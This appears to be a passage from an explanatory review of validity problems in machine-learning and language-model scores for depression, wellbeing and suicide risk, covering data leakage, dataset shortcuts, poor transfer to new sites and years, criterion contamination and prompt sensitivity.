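Khan and colleagues measured the effect with a simple classifier that labels each test piece by a majority vote of the five most similar training pieces. With uncut trials, it was right about 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Cutting each trial into 6 pieces raised accuracy to over 90 percent, and using 60 pieces raised it to almost 100 percent. When the researchers kept all pieces of a trial together in either the training set or the test set, accuracy stayed near 52 percent regardless of the number of pieces. Six pieces are enough to cause the problem because a test piece then has about four others from its own trial in the training set, and three votes out of five decide the label.

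Cutting up the trials also gave the classifier more examples to learn from. To rule this out as the reason for the higher accuracy, the researchers fitted an EEG cap to a watermelon. They recorded for more than an hour, divided the recording into 40 one-minute "trials" and gave each trial a random label. Accuracy rose in much the same way when they cut these trials into smaller pieces, even though no method can genuinely predict random labels. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) had reported an earlier experiment with ten watermelons and attributed such inflation to the similarity between nearby moments of a recording.

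Tuning a model's settings on the test data also inflated accuracy, from 50.5 to 77.6 percent on the watermelon recordings and from 62.5 to 84.4 percent for pleasantness in DEAP. Selecting features from the whole dataset added 17 percentage points on the watermelon and 15 on DEAP. Without these errors, accuracy on DEAP was around 62 percent in both comparisons, or 59 percent in the feature comparison after adjusting for unequal numbers of high and low ratings. The DEAP recordings may therefore contain some information about people's feelings, but far less than the published accuracies suggest.

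### Choosing the winner on the test set

Leakage can also happen after training. Researchers often save a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and report the copy with the best test score. In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) found that, for one type of model, choosing among 80 copies instead of 5 raised the score by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing. On other trials from the same session, the score changed by −1.2 points, within the margin of error.

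Some of these gains are real. When Suo and colleagues trained the same type of model on one session and tested it on another, choosing from a wider set of options raised the score by 8.1 points, and 4.5 of those points carried over to trials that were not used to make the choice. If a paper reports only the best score, readers can't tell how much of it would carry over.

Small test sets make this worse. Many papers compare depression models on the official test set of E-DAIC, which has only 56 of the collection's 275 interviews. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tried 96 versions of a model. The version that did best on the official test ranked 41st in cross-validation on the other 219 people. It also came first only 32 percent of the time when they repeatedly drew new samples from the 56, so a research group that reports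 such a winner may simply have been lucky.

### Questions that reveal the answer

A flaw that runs through the whole dataset cannot be detected even with a perfect split between training and test data. One such flaw is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in both sets but is not a sign of the construct. DAIC-WOZ, which E-DAIC extends, contains an example. An animated character called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, interviewed 189 people using a fixed set of 191 prompts. The depression labels come from a questionnaire.

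Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on either the participants' answers or Ellie's prompts. A transformer, a neural network that processes words in context, reached an average F1 of 0.72 from the answers and 0.84 from the prompts. A graph-based model, which relies more on keywords, reached 0.85 and 0.88. With only 35 interviews in the evaluation set, these scores correspond to nine errors from the answers and five from the prompts for the transformer, and five and four for the graph model. The graph model's two results differ by only one interview, but a model given none of the participant's words should have done far worse.

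The prompts were informative because Ellie's questions depended on the answers. Someone who reported a diagnosis of depression would be asked follow-up questions such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now", from which a model can infer the answer. The transformer did just as well with only the second half of Ellie's prompts, where most of these questions occur, but dropped to 0.60 with only the first half. To show how much this shortcut could raise a score, the researchers combined the two graph models and reached 0.90, the highest text-based result on this dataset at the time.

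*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three datasets. E-DAIC uses a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains interviews in Italian with 116 people, 64 of whom a clinician had diagnosed with depression, and its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table shows average F1 scores on the data used to develop the models.

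| Dataset | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Transformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Transformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Results on the separate test sets were mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, the transformer did better with the participants' words (0.68 against 0.53), while the graph model did slightly better with the interviewer's (0.62 against 0.59). On E-DAIC, the transformer did better with the interviewer's words (0.56 against 0.40), but the graph model's F1 for the depressed group was higher with the participants' (0.47 against 0.33). The shortcut clearly exists, but the interviewer's words had a large and consistent advantage only on ANDROIDS, which has no separate test set.

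It is less clear why they were so informative there. The graph model relied on questions about family, the past week and work, which interviewers could ask anyone. Part of the explanation may be the transcripts, which speech recognition software produced for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. One E-DAIC transcript has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably made up. If the recordings of patients and controls differed in quality, errors like this could differ too.

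A follow-up question carries information because it reflects something the participant said. But a model that relies on such questions needs an interviewer who has already noticed the problem, and an employee's emails would contain no interviewer's questions for it to use.

### Microphones, clinics and videos

Audio recordings can contain shortcuts that have nothing to do with speech. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a model detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy from the silent parts of recordings. In the paper's own test on E-DAIC, one model scored an F1 of 0.74 whether it had the full recording, only the silences or only the first second, which rarely contained participant speech. The F1 in this test weights each group by its size, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, and the matching scores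 don't prove that the model used a shortcut. It may have picked up differences in background noise or learned little from any of the recordings.

Combining datasets can create a shortcut that none of them contains alone. Suppose half of 100 people recorded at a psychiatric clinic are depressed, compared with a tenth of 100 people recorded at a university. A model that recognizes the clinic's microphone can give everyone recorded there a higher score without using any sign of depression. It will then rank a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression 74 percent of the time, counting each tie as half. This is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74, where chance is 0.50.

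Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, found this problem in five speech datasets, in which between 11 and 52 percent of speakers were depressed. Predicting depression only from which dataset a speaker came from gave an AUC of 0.70. Models trained on the combined data scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on new speakers from the same datasets, but between 0.43 and 0.48 on a dataset left out of training. The researchers dropped some speakers so that about 19 percent were depressed in every dataset. For one model, this reduced the gap between the two tests from 0.21 to 0.02. Dropping a similar number of speakers without changing the proportions left the gap at 0.21, so the smaller sample did not explain the reduction.

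In some EEG datasets, a model can score well by recognizing which film clip a person watched instead of the person's emotion. The designers of SEED labeled each clip as positive, neutral or negative, and every recording made during a clip has that clip's label. Testing the model on new people does not reveal the problem, because they watched the same clips. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) tested published models on SEED and a similar dataset with both new people and new clips. Accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower than when only the people were new. DEAP does not have this fault because its participants rated their own feelings. The problem continues on SEED, where two methods published in 2025 reported accuracies of 92 and 98 percent.

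### Another year, campus or country

A model can avoid leakage and shortcuts and still fail elsewhere, because how behavior relates to depression may differ from place to place. The most direct tests of this come from research on predicting depression from phones and wearable devices. *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt nine published methods and tested them on data from more than 500 students at two American universities. On average, the methods scored 19 points below their published results. When the researchers trained existing methods on three datasets and tested them on a fourth, the best reached an AUC of only 0.54.

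A follow-up, *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), covers four years and reports balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The best method scored 0.69 when trained on the earlier part of each student's data and tested on the later part. On a year left out of training, it scored 0.50, which is chance. Part of the 0.69 may have come from recognizing the students. With 50 days of data from each of 705 students, a simple model could identify which student a new day of data came from 46 percent of the time. Recognizing a student helps because a student who is depressed one month is often still depressed the next. Relying on recognition might be acceptable in an app that follows the same users and already has their questionnaire answers, but it is leakage in an app that scores strangers.

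In all four years, students who slept less and unlocked their phones more at night tended to have higher depression scores, although the correlations were weak. Other relations could become unreliable when circumstances changed, as they did in the pandemic. Daily step counts fell by nearly half after it began, so a model that had correctly learned to associate few steps with depression would have flagged many students who were simply staying at home.

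More recent results are similar. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 reports of mood and stress from 282 students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022. The best models had an average AUC of 0.60 for later reports by the same students, 0.57 for new students in the same year and 0.54 for a different year. Zhang and colleagues warn that the participants, devices and questionnaires also changed between years, so the passage of time may not explain the drop. Even 0.60 is poor, which matters more than the drop to anyone thinking of using such a score. Students may also be easier to predict than other people. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites another study in which predicting depression from location data worked substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

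Models of speech and text have also transferred poorly. Ishikawa and Duke tested a Chinese text model that had an F1 of about 0.95 on its own dataset. On another Chinese dataset of 36 people, its average F1 was 0.27, about what it would get by giving everyone the same label. Its AUC was 0.67, so it could still rank people to some extent, and a new cut-off might have recovered some of its accuracy. On a third Chinese dataset, the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.56, depending on how severe the symptoms had to be to count as depression. That is around chance level, so no new cut-off could have fixed the problem.

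Models sometimes transfer partly to a new population. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) combined English recordings from the general population with German recordings from people with multiple sclerosis. Its models reached a balanced accuracy of 66 percent in the German group. This suggests that some signs of depression in speech remain detectable in another language and in people with another illness, though 66 percent is too low for diagnosis.

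### Which check catches which failure

A drop in accuracy can have any of these causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Failure | Check | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Split the data by trial, session or person before doing anything else, and repeat the analysis with random labels | Accuracy falls with the correct split, or random labels give better results than chance |
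| Shortcut in all the data | Train a model on material that should be uninformative, such as the interviewer's questions or the silences | This model does about as well as the original |
| Real relation that does not transfer | Test the unchanged model at another site or in another year, then train a new one there | The old model fails and the new one succeeds |

Researchers have to assign random labels to whole trials, as in the watermelon test. If they shuffled the labels of individual pieces, pieces from the same minute would no longer share a label, and the test would miss the leakage. The right way to split the data depends on how the score will be used. It has to be tested on new people if it is meant for new employees, and on a new company if it is meant for one. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a standard information sheet with each model, covering eight types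 of leakage, to make such choices visible.

Testing a model at a new site can expose all three failures but cannot show which ones are responsible, so Plank and colleagues could not explain why their depression model did poorly on clinic patients. A model can also do well at a new site while still relying on a shortcut. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC use the same interview format, so a model that relies on Ellie's questions about therapy could work on both. A new model trained at the second site may rely on a shortcut specific to that site, so researchers would have to check it in the same way.

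A model that passes every check can predict its label in new places without relying on shortcuts, but the checks all use the label as the truth. In DAIC-WOZ, the label means a score of at least 10 on a depression questionnaire. A model that detected only general distress could predict this label in every country and every year, and the checks would not reveal this because none requires a comparison with anxiety measures. Researchers would also have to determine how much of the agreement arises because participants describe the same symptoms in the interview and on the questionnaire.

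## Can language models measure depression and wellbeing from what people say?

To score depression from language, researchers collect something a person has said or written, such as an interview, a diary or social media posts. They either train a model on text from people whose questionnaire scores they know, or ask a general-purpose language model to rate each symptom from the text. They then compare the model's scores with a questionnaire or a clinician's assessment. On one widely used questionnaire, the PHQ-9, people report how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and the usual screening threshold is a total of 10 out of 27. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, omits the question about suicidal thoughts.

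Published correlations between language models' depression and wellbeing scores and the criteria used to validate them range from about 0.2 to 0.9. Much of this variation seems to depend on how closely the text follows the questions behind the criterion.

### Two interviews with the same people

Li, Hussain, Gupta and Oltmanns tested this in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* by keeping the people and the models the same and changing only the text. They recruited 110 participants at a university, with an average age of 20. Each participant filled in the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires, then gave a life-history interview. This interview resembled a first appointment with a therapist and covered education, relationships, daily habits, health and plans for the future. Next came a diagnostic interview with ten yes-or-no questions about depression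 in the past two weeks, drawn from the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Each person's interview score was the number of symptoms present.

The researchers gave the two transcripts separately to three models, all of which are now old. For each of the ten symptoms, the model had to find evidence from the past two weeks, answer yes or no, and rate its confidence. If a transcript did not mention a symptom, the model had to answer no. For the comparison with the PHQ-9, they also gave the models that questionnaire's items.

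| Model | Interview score, from diagnostic interview | Interview score, from life history | PHQ-9, from diagnostic interview | PHQ-9, from life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost reproduced the interview score when given the diagnostic interview (a correlation of 0.90), but the correlation was much lower when it was given the life history (0.57). The two transcripts were about equally useful for estimating scores on the PHQ-9, which participants had completed separately. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.39 to 0.66, so a modest difference between the transcripts could have gone undetected, though one as large as the difference between 0.90 and 0.57 probably would not have.

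### When the text contains the answers

Criterion contamination explains most of the 0.90. Suppose the interviewer asks whether a participant has felt tired nearly every day, and the participant says yes. The interviewer records a 1, and the model, given the same answer, also returns a 1. The two scores agree whether or not the participant is really tired. If an exhausted participant says no out of embarrassment, both scores will be wrong.

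For this reason, Li, Hussain and colleagues treat the 0.90 as evidence of reliability. The model acted as a second scorer of the same interview. A clinic could use such a model to check its interviewers' scoring. To find out whether the model can detect depression, researchers need text and a criterion that come from different sources.

The attenuation ceiling also suggests that the model and the interviewer shared errors. The ten interview items had an internal consistency of 0.66. If that figure is the score's reliability, even an error-free independent measure could correlate with the score at no more than 0.81, but the observed correlation was 0.90.

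The argument from the ceiling is weaker than the argument from the study's design. The ceiling is based on internal consistency, which can understate reliability when items cover symptoms as different as guilt and appetite. Raters agreed closely on individual items (median intraclass correlation 0.93), and if differences between raters were the only source of error, the ceiling would be about 0.96. But rater agreement doesn't account for errors in the participants' own answers. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.80 to 0.93, which just includes values below the ceiling based on internal consistency.

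The interview score itself correlated only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that copied the interviewer perfectly would also have correlated 0.58 with it. The fall from 0.90 to 0.53 therefore doesn't show that the model did badly. If the model's departures from the interview score were unrelated to the PHQ-9, its expected correlation with the questionnaire would be 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52, close to the observed 0.53.

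The life-history result is more surprising, because the same calculation gives 0.33 (0.57 × 0.58) but the observed correlation was 0.55. The life histories may have contained information about depression that ten yes-or-no questions missed. The models were also scoring the PHQ-9's items instead of the interview's, and this change of prompt could explain part of the difference.

The life history was also not completely separate from the criterion. Its questions covered sleep and appetite, two of the ten symptoms, although leaving out either one changed the correlations by about 0.04 or less. The diagnostic interview came directly after the life history, so what a participant had just said could have influenced how the interviewer scored an ambiguous answer.

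Li, Hussain and colleagues review earlier studies that show a similar pattern. Weisenburger and colleagues predicted PHQ-9 scores from the answers people gave in their own words to the PHQ-9 questions, with a correlation of 0.73. Park and colleagues predicted scores on a depression scale from Facebook posts, with a correlation of 0.37. The two-interview design was needed because these studies used different people, models and criteria.

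Synthetic data can be contaminated even more directly. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had language models play invented people, fill in questionnaires and explain each answer. Statistical models using features of the explanations and the invented people's traits accounted for up to 56 percent of the variation in PHQ-9 scores. But the same language model had written both the answers and the explanations. On transcripts of real speech from 63 depressed patients and 52 other people, accuracy was at most 68 percent, while calling everyone depressed would have been right 55 percent of the time. De Duro and colleagues say that synthetic data cannot replace validation on humans.

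### What a correlation of 0.5 is worth

By the standards of psychological research, 0.57 is a strong result. Li, Hussain and colleagues cite reviews showing that measures of the same kind, such as two depression questionnaires, usually correlate above 0.50, and measures using different methods above 0.30. The model's scores from the life histories also agreed with the PHQ-9 about as well as the diagnostic interview did.

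A correlation of this size can help when someone has to choose among many people. Suppose a university has 20 appointments for 100 students and wants to reach the 20 who are most depressed. Choosing at random would reach four of them on average. If a score correlates 0.50 with severity and both follow bell curves, choosing the 20 highest scorers would reach about nine. The remaining appointments would go to less depressed students, so about 11 of the 20 most depressed would not get one.

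The same correlation is much less informative about an individual. PHQ-9 scores in the two-interview study had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Predicting them from a score that correlates 0.55 with them reduces the typical error from 4.8 points to 4.0. A student with a predicted PHQ-9 of 10 could easily have an actual score anywhere from 2 to 18, which spans minimal to moderately severe depression.

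GPT-4 Turbo was even less accurate about particular symptoms. When it identified a symptom from a life history, the diagnostic interview confirmed the symptom only 37 percent of the time, and the model missed 60 percent of the symptoms that were present. Its overall accuracy was 79 percent, but answering no every time would have been right about 82 percent of the time, because participants had an average of only 1.8 of the 10 symptoms.

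Many false alarms came from past distress. The model treated remarks about getting better, or about a family history of mental illness, as signs of current depression. A better model could learn to track when things happened. Other errors involved symptoms that participants never mentioned, which even a better model could not recover. One participant described a healthy diet without mentioning a change in appetite, then reported one in the diagnostic interview.

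Models also tend to make the most errors on people whose questionnaire scores are close to the threshold. *Depression and Anxiety Prediction Using Deep Language Models and Transfer Learning* (2024) reports accuracy near 90 percent for people with very low or very high scores, but close to 50 percent for people near the threshold of 10. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since scores of 9 and 10 differ by only one point but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The same model will therefore have higher overall accuracy in a sample with fewer borderline cases.

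### Different models, different patients

Each of these results depends on a particular model and prompt. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested how much that choice matters by scoring the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews in 880 ways, using combinations of 11 openly available models, five sets of instructions, and several answer formats and scoring rules. Among the combinations that summed ratings of separate symptoms, the choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5 percent.

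Some combinations ranked people well but differed in how many they flagged as depressed. Lin compared typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). Among 100 people, 30 of whom were above the PHQ-8 threshold, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one. Like the bathroom scale that adds 4 kg, a model can put people in the right order and still score everyone too high, and the AUC won't show this error.

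Minor details of the prompt had similar effects. When the answer options were lettered A to D, reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, even though the interviews and symptom descriptions were the same.

Resetting each threshold using questionnaire scores from 40 local participants solved part of the problem. Lin looked at combinations with an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40 people. Their average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the chance that two combinations disagreed about someone fell from 40 to 20 percent. But about 70 percent of the participants were below the PHQ-8 threshold, so classifying everyone as not depressed would have been almost as accurate.

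Resetting a threshold changes how many people a model flags but not how it ranks them. When Lin made every combination select the same number of people, two reasonably accurate combinations still classified 18 percent of the participants differently. A clinic that switched models could get a referral list of the same length with different names.

Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, recommend that researchers using language models as psychological measures define the construct first, ask about it in several ways, check that the ratings are internally consistent, and treat human ratings as another imperfect measure instead of the truth. However, among Lin's combinations that rated the eight symptoms separately, internal consistency was high (a median of 0.91) but had almost no relation to accuracy. A halo effect could explain this, because ratings that all follow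 one overall impression agree with each other even if the impression is wrong. Agreement between different wordings of the instructions was a better guide to accuracy, but it did not identify anything better than a sensible default prompt.

Lin's results support combining scores from several models and prompts. Participants' scores, averaged over many models and prompts, explained 53 percent of the variation in PHQ-8 scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.73. Part of that agreement probably comes from overlap with the questionnaire, because the interviews included some questions about depression and its treatment.

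All of Lin's models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. The larger ones ranked people better, and their different versions made more similar decisions, so the best current models may depend less on the prompt. They could still differ in where they set the cutoff. A vendor can easily check this by scoring the same interviews with several models and prompts.

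### Wellbeing is more than one construct

A low depression score does not mean that someone is doing well, so some researchers try to measure wellbeing directly. The term covers several constructs. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. Mood is how they feel at the moment or over a short period. Flourishing, also called eudaimonic wellbeing, concerns purpose, personal growth and good relationships. The parent of a newborn may be irritable and exhausted, fairly satisfied with life, and have a stronger sense of purpose than ever. This parent's wellbeing score could be high or low depending on which construct it represents.

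Researchers have tried to predict these constructs from different kinds of text. Kjell and colleagues asked people directly about their satisfaction and harmony in life. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland spending a minute or two describing a typical day in the COVID-19 lockdown. *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2017) and *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used Facebook posts.

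| Text | Construct | Highest correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about satisfaction and harmony in life (Kjell and colleagues) | Life satisfaction | 0.80 |
| Description of a day in lockdown (Loweimi and colleagues) | Flourishing | 0.44 |
| Facebook posts (Chen and colleagues) | Life satisfaction | 0.36 |
| Facebook posts (Bonner and colleagues) | Meaning | 0.29 |
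| Facebook posts (Bonner and colleagues) | Happiness | 0.27 |
| Facebook posts (Bonner and colleagues) | Psychological richness (a varied and interesting life) | 0.21 |

As with depression, correlations were highest when researchers asked people about the construct itself. The two rows for life satisfaction give the clearest comparison, but the studies used different models and participants as well as different text.

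In the summary of the lockdown study, Loweimi and colleagues report correlations of "up to 0.8 on 80% of the data", much higher than 0.44. They got this result by leaving out the recordings whose predictions were furthest from the person's questionnaire score. They suggest that these recordings contained too little information, but this procedure raises a correlation whatever the recordings contain. If predictions and questionnaire scores are completely unrelated and follow the same bell curve, keeping the best-predicted 75 percent produces a correlation of about 0.46. If the correlation starts at 0.44, the same selection raises it to about 0.75. Nobody could select recordings this way in practice, because it requires already knowing the questionnaire scores.

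The highest rank correlation in that study, 0.50 for one of the 12 models, is also easy to misread. Its p-value was 0.667, but a correlation that large would be highly significant in a sample of 111 people. The two numbers fit a sample of three, so the model probably returned usable scores for only three recordings. Among the other models, the highest correlation was the 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models' average predicted scores ranged from 54 to 86, while participants' actual average was 92. An organization that used one of these models to report its staff's level of wellbeing would get a figure that depended heavily on which model it chose.

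In the Facebook results, language did not always improve on predictions from facts that are easier to collect. Bonner and colleagues studied 2,644 full-time workers in the United States. Age, gender, income and education alone predicted happiness with a correlation of 0.23 and meaning with a correlation of 0.26. Adding language features did not significantly improve either prediction, but it raised the correlation for psychological richness from 0.13 to 0.21. The posts were also poor at separating happiness from meaning, since all the themes that went with higher meaning, such as family, gratitude and religion, also went with higher happiness.

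Even when researchers agree on a construct, the way they combine sentence scores into one score can change the conclusion. Kim (2026), in *Robust to Which Measure?*, analyzed 351,734 accounts of personal relationships to see whether more complex stories are more emotional. Kim first averaged the positive and negative sentence scores in each story and took the absolute value of the result. Its correlation with complexity was −0.061. But positive and negative sentences cancel out in this average. A story with one sentence at +0.8 and another at −0.6 scores only 0.1, about the same as a story with hardly any emotion. Averaging the absolute values of the sentence scores instead gives 0.7. The correlation was 0.186 with that measure and 0.220 with a similar one that gives more weight to strong emotions.

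All three correlations are small, and they concern the emotional tone of a text, not the writer's wellbeing. But the same choice affects scores of people's states. Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, reanalyzed a dataset in which 145 people had described whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks. They scored the answers without training a model. They drew a line through an embedding space from words such as "sad" to words such as "happy", and used each text's position along that line as its score. When they scored each answer as a whole, the correlation with a depression questionnaire was 0.13, after correction for the questionnaire's measurement error. Scoring the sentences separately and averaging them raised it to 0.50. When participants chose words from a list instead of writing a text, the correlation was 0.87.

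Asking people directly about a state usually gives the highest correlations, but it reintroduces contamination and makes it easier for people to guess what is being measured. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) tested the opposite approach, scoring personality, intellect and emotional intelligence from 133 people's answers to a chatbot's questions about their vocational interests. For personality and intellect, the scores agreed with self-reports and distinguished the constructs about as well as scores from relevant questions did. This did not hold for emotional intelligence with trained prediction models, though general-purpose language models did better.

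This is encouraging for scoring text that people produced for another reason, such as the work messages in the burnout case. However, Li studied traits, which are fairly stable and may affect how someone talks about almost anything, whereas depression or burnout can come and go within months. To show that unrelated questions also work for states, researchers would have to follow the same people and check that the scores change when the state does.

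### Depression, anxiety or general distress?

A score can agree well with a depression questionnaire because it measures distress of any kind. For example, *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) trained a model on recordings of 23,743 people talking about subjects such as a favorite holiday or sport, so their words could not contain the answers to a symptom questionnaire. On 5,353 other people, the model's true positive and true negative rates were both about 71 percent. It gives separate scores for depression and anxiety, but the two scores correlated 0.999, compared with 0.846 for the questionnaires that supplied the labels.

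A user who sees both scores will think they have two pieces of information about a person, when they have one. Abramenko and colleagues say they do not know why the scores are so much more alike than the labels. One possible explanation is that a person's voice contains information about the distress common to both conditions but none about what is specific to each. Suppose the depression questionnaire measures G + D and the anxiety questionnaire measures G + A, where G is the common distress and D and A are the specific parts. The best prediction of either questionnaire from voice is then an estimate of G plus a constant, so the two predictions correlate perfectly, however different the conditions are. The model's design may also contribute, since both scores come from the same internal features.

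The researchers also tried to show that the model uses the voice and not only the words. They cloned the voices from 590 recordings and had the synthetic voices narrate the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The true positive and true negative rates fell from 70 to 62 percent but remained above chance, so the model can extract something relevant from the sound of a voice. But a cloned voice also preserves clues to a speaker's age and sex, which are both related to depression, so the experiment does not establish that the model detects depression itself.

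Scores from text have a similar problem, because unpleasant words can express worry, grief or anger as well as depression. In Luongo and colleagues' study, VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text's words are, did about as well as the embedding method when people answered with single words or short phrases. Luongo and colleagues compared their depression scores with depression questionnaires and their worry scores with anxiety and worry questionnaires. A test of discriminant validity would also need to compare the depression scores with the anxiety and worry questionnaires, and the worry scores with the depression questionnaires. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) checked an anxiety classifier against depression scores because its clinical interviews came with a depression questionnaire. The paper acknowledges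 that this check supports only a claim about general psychological distress.

Lin compared the 880 sets of ratings with the PHQ-8 and a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Only 4 percent of the sets correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with the PTSD questionnaire. Among people below the threshold for depression, those with more PTSD symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. Participants who talked more were also flagged more often. But the two questionnaires correlated 0.84 with each other, so even a perfect depression score would have correlated only a little more strongly with the PHQ-8.

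This last difficulty affects every attempt to separate depression from anxiety by using questionnaires. If two questionnaires have equal spread, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average reliability − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

With reliabilities of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.85, the difference between the depression and anxiety scores has a reliability of only 0.33. By the attenuation formula, no independent score could correlate more than about 0.58 with that difference. A model may therefore fail to predict who is more depressed than anxious partly because the questionnaires measure the difference unreliably.

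Some evidence suggests that language contains information specific to a construct. Kjell and colleagues' predicted scores for harmony and life satisfaction were almost identical, but a model they trained to predict the difference between the two questionnaire scores reached a correlation of 0.34. Answers about harmony also predicted the harmony questionnaire better than the satisfaction questionnaire (0.74 against 0.61 for free text), although answers about satisfaction predicted both about equally well. Developers of depression scores could also train models on the differences between questionnaires instead of training a separate model for each one.

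Researchers could also have models focus on the symptoms that differ between depression and anxiety. When *ALIGNS* analyzed anxiety and depression items together, most fell into two groups, and specific symptoms distinguished the conditions better than general distress did. A model that rates loss of pleasure and uncontrollable worry separately might therefore distinguish the conditions better than one that rates depression and anxiety as wholes. Testing this would require clinicians' assessments of people who have one condition without the other, because in a sample where most depressed people are also anxious, a score for general distress would appear to measure either condition.

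## What would validate a score of future risk?

Suppose the vendor of the burnout score also sells a score for each employee's risk of going on long-term sick leave in the next six months. This second score looks easier to check because, although nobody can observe burnout directly, payroll records will show after six months who went on leave. The criterion is an event rather than another questionnaire, and if the vendor stores the scores in advance, the outcome cannot influence them.

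Researchers have studied this kind of prediction closely for suicide and self-harm. Comparing scores with later outcomes has told them less than one might expect about whether the scores are valid, because the events are rare, hospital records miss many of them, and anyone who sees a high score will try to prevent the event.

### Three meanings of "high risk"

A label such as "high suicide risk" could mean that a person is suicidal now, is more likely than most to attempt suicide within some period, or needs help. Often only some of these are true of the same person. A man who survived an attempt ten years ago may have no suicidal thoughts today but still have an above-average probability of another attempt. A student who thinks about suicide every week may be very unlikely to die this year and still need help badly.

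Each claim needs different evidence. A clinician can check the claim about the present by interviewing the person the same day. Checking a probability means following many people for a stated period. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and 29 tests of models on new data, and found that about 10 percent specified no clear period. A claim about need requires an experiment showing that people with high scores benefit from help.

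Screening tools can mix these meanings. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied a mental health chatbot that alerts clinicians when a user may be suicidal. The clinicians then asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and counted any "yes" as a positive result. In the first phase, 7 of 22 people were positive, but none said they were thinking of killing themselves at that moment. Two of the seven denied any current suicidal thoughts and were positive because of an earlier attempt.

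The present state can also change quickly. In the second phase, 83 people who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire answered it again after 30 days, and 45 of them no longer reported any. A score that was correct for all of them on the first day would have been out of date for more than half of them a month later.

### What prediction models achieve

Suicide prediction was poor before machine learning. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a 2017 study by Franklin and colleagues found that 50 years of research had produced predictions only marginally better than chance. The same review describes a 2019 analysis by Belsher and colleagues of 17 machine-learning models. Most of the models ranked people well, with an AUC of at least 0.80. But for deaths by suicide, most had a positive predictive value of 1 percent or less,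 so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 studies with 35 million records. A cohort study follows a whole group of people and counts the events that occur, while a case-control study starts with people who had the event and selects others for comparison.

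| Outcome and design | AUC | True positive rate | True negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
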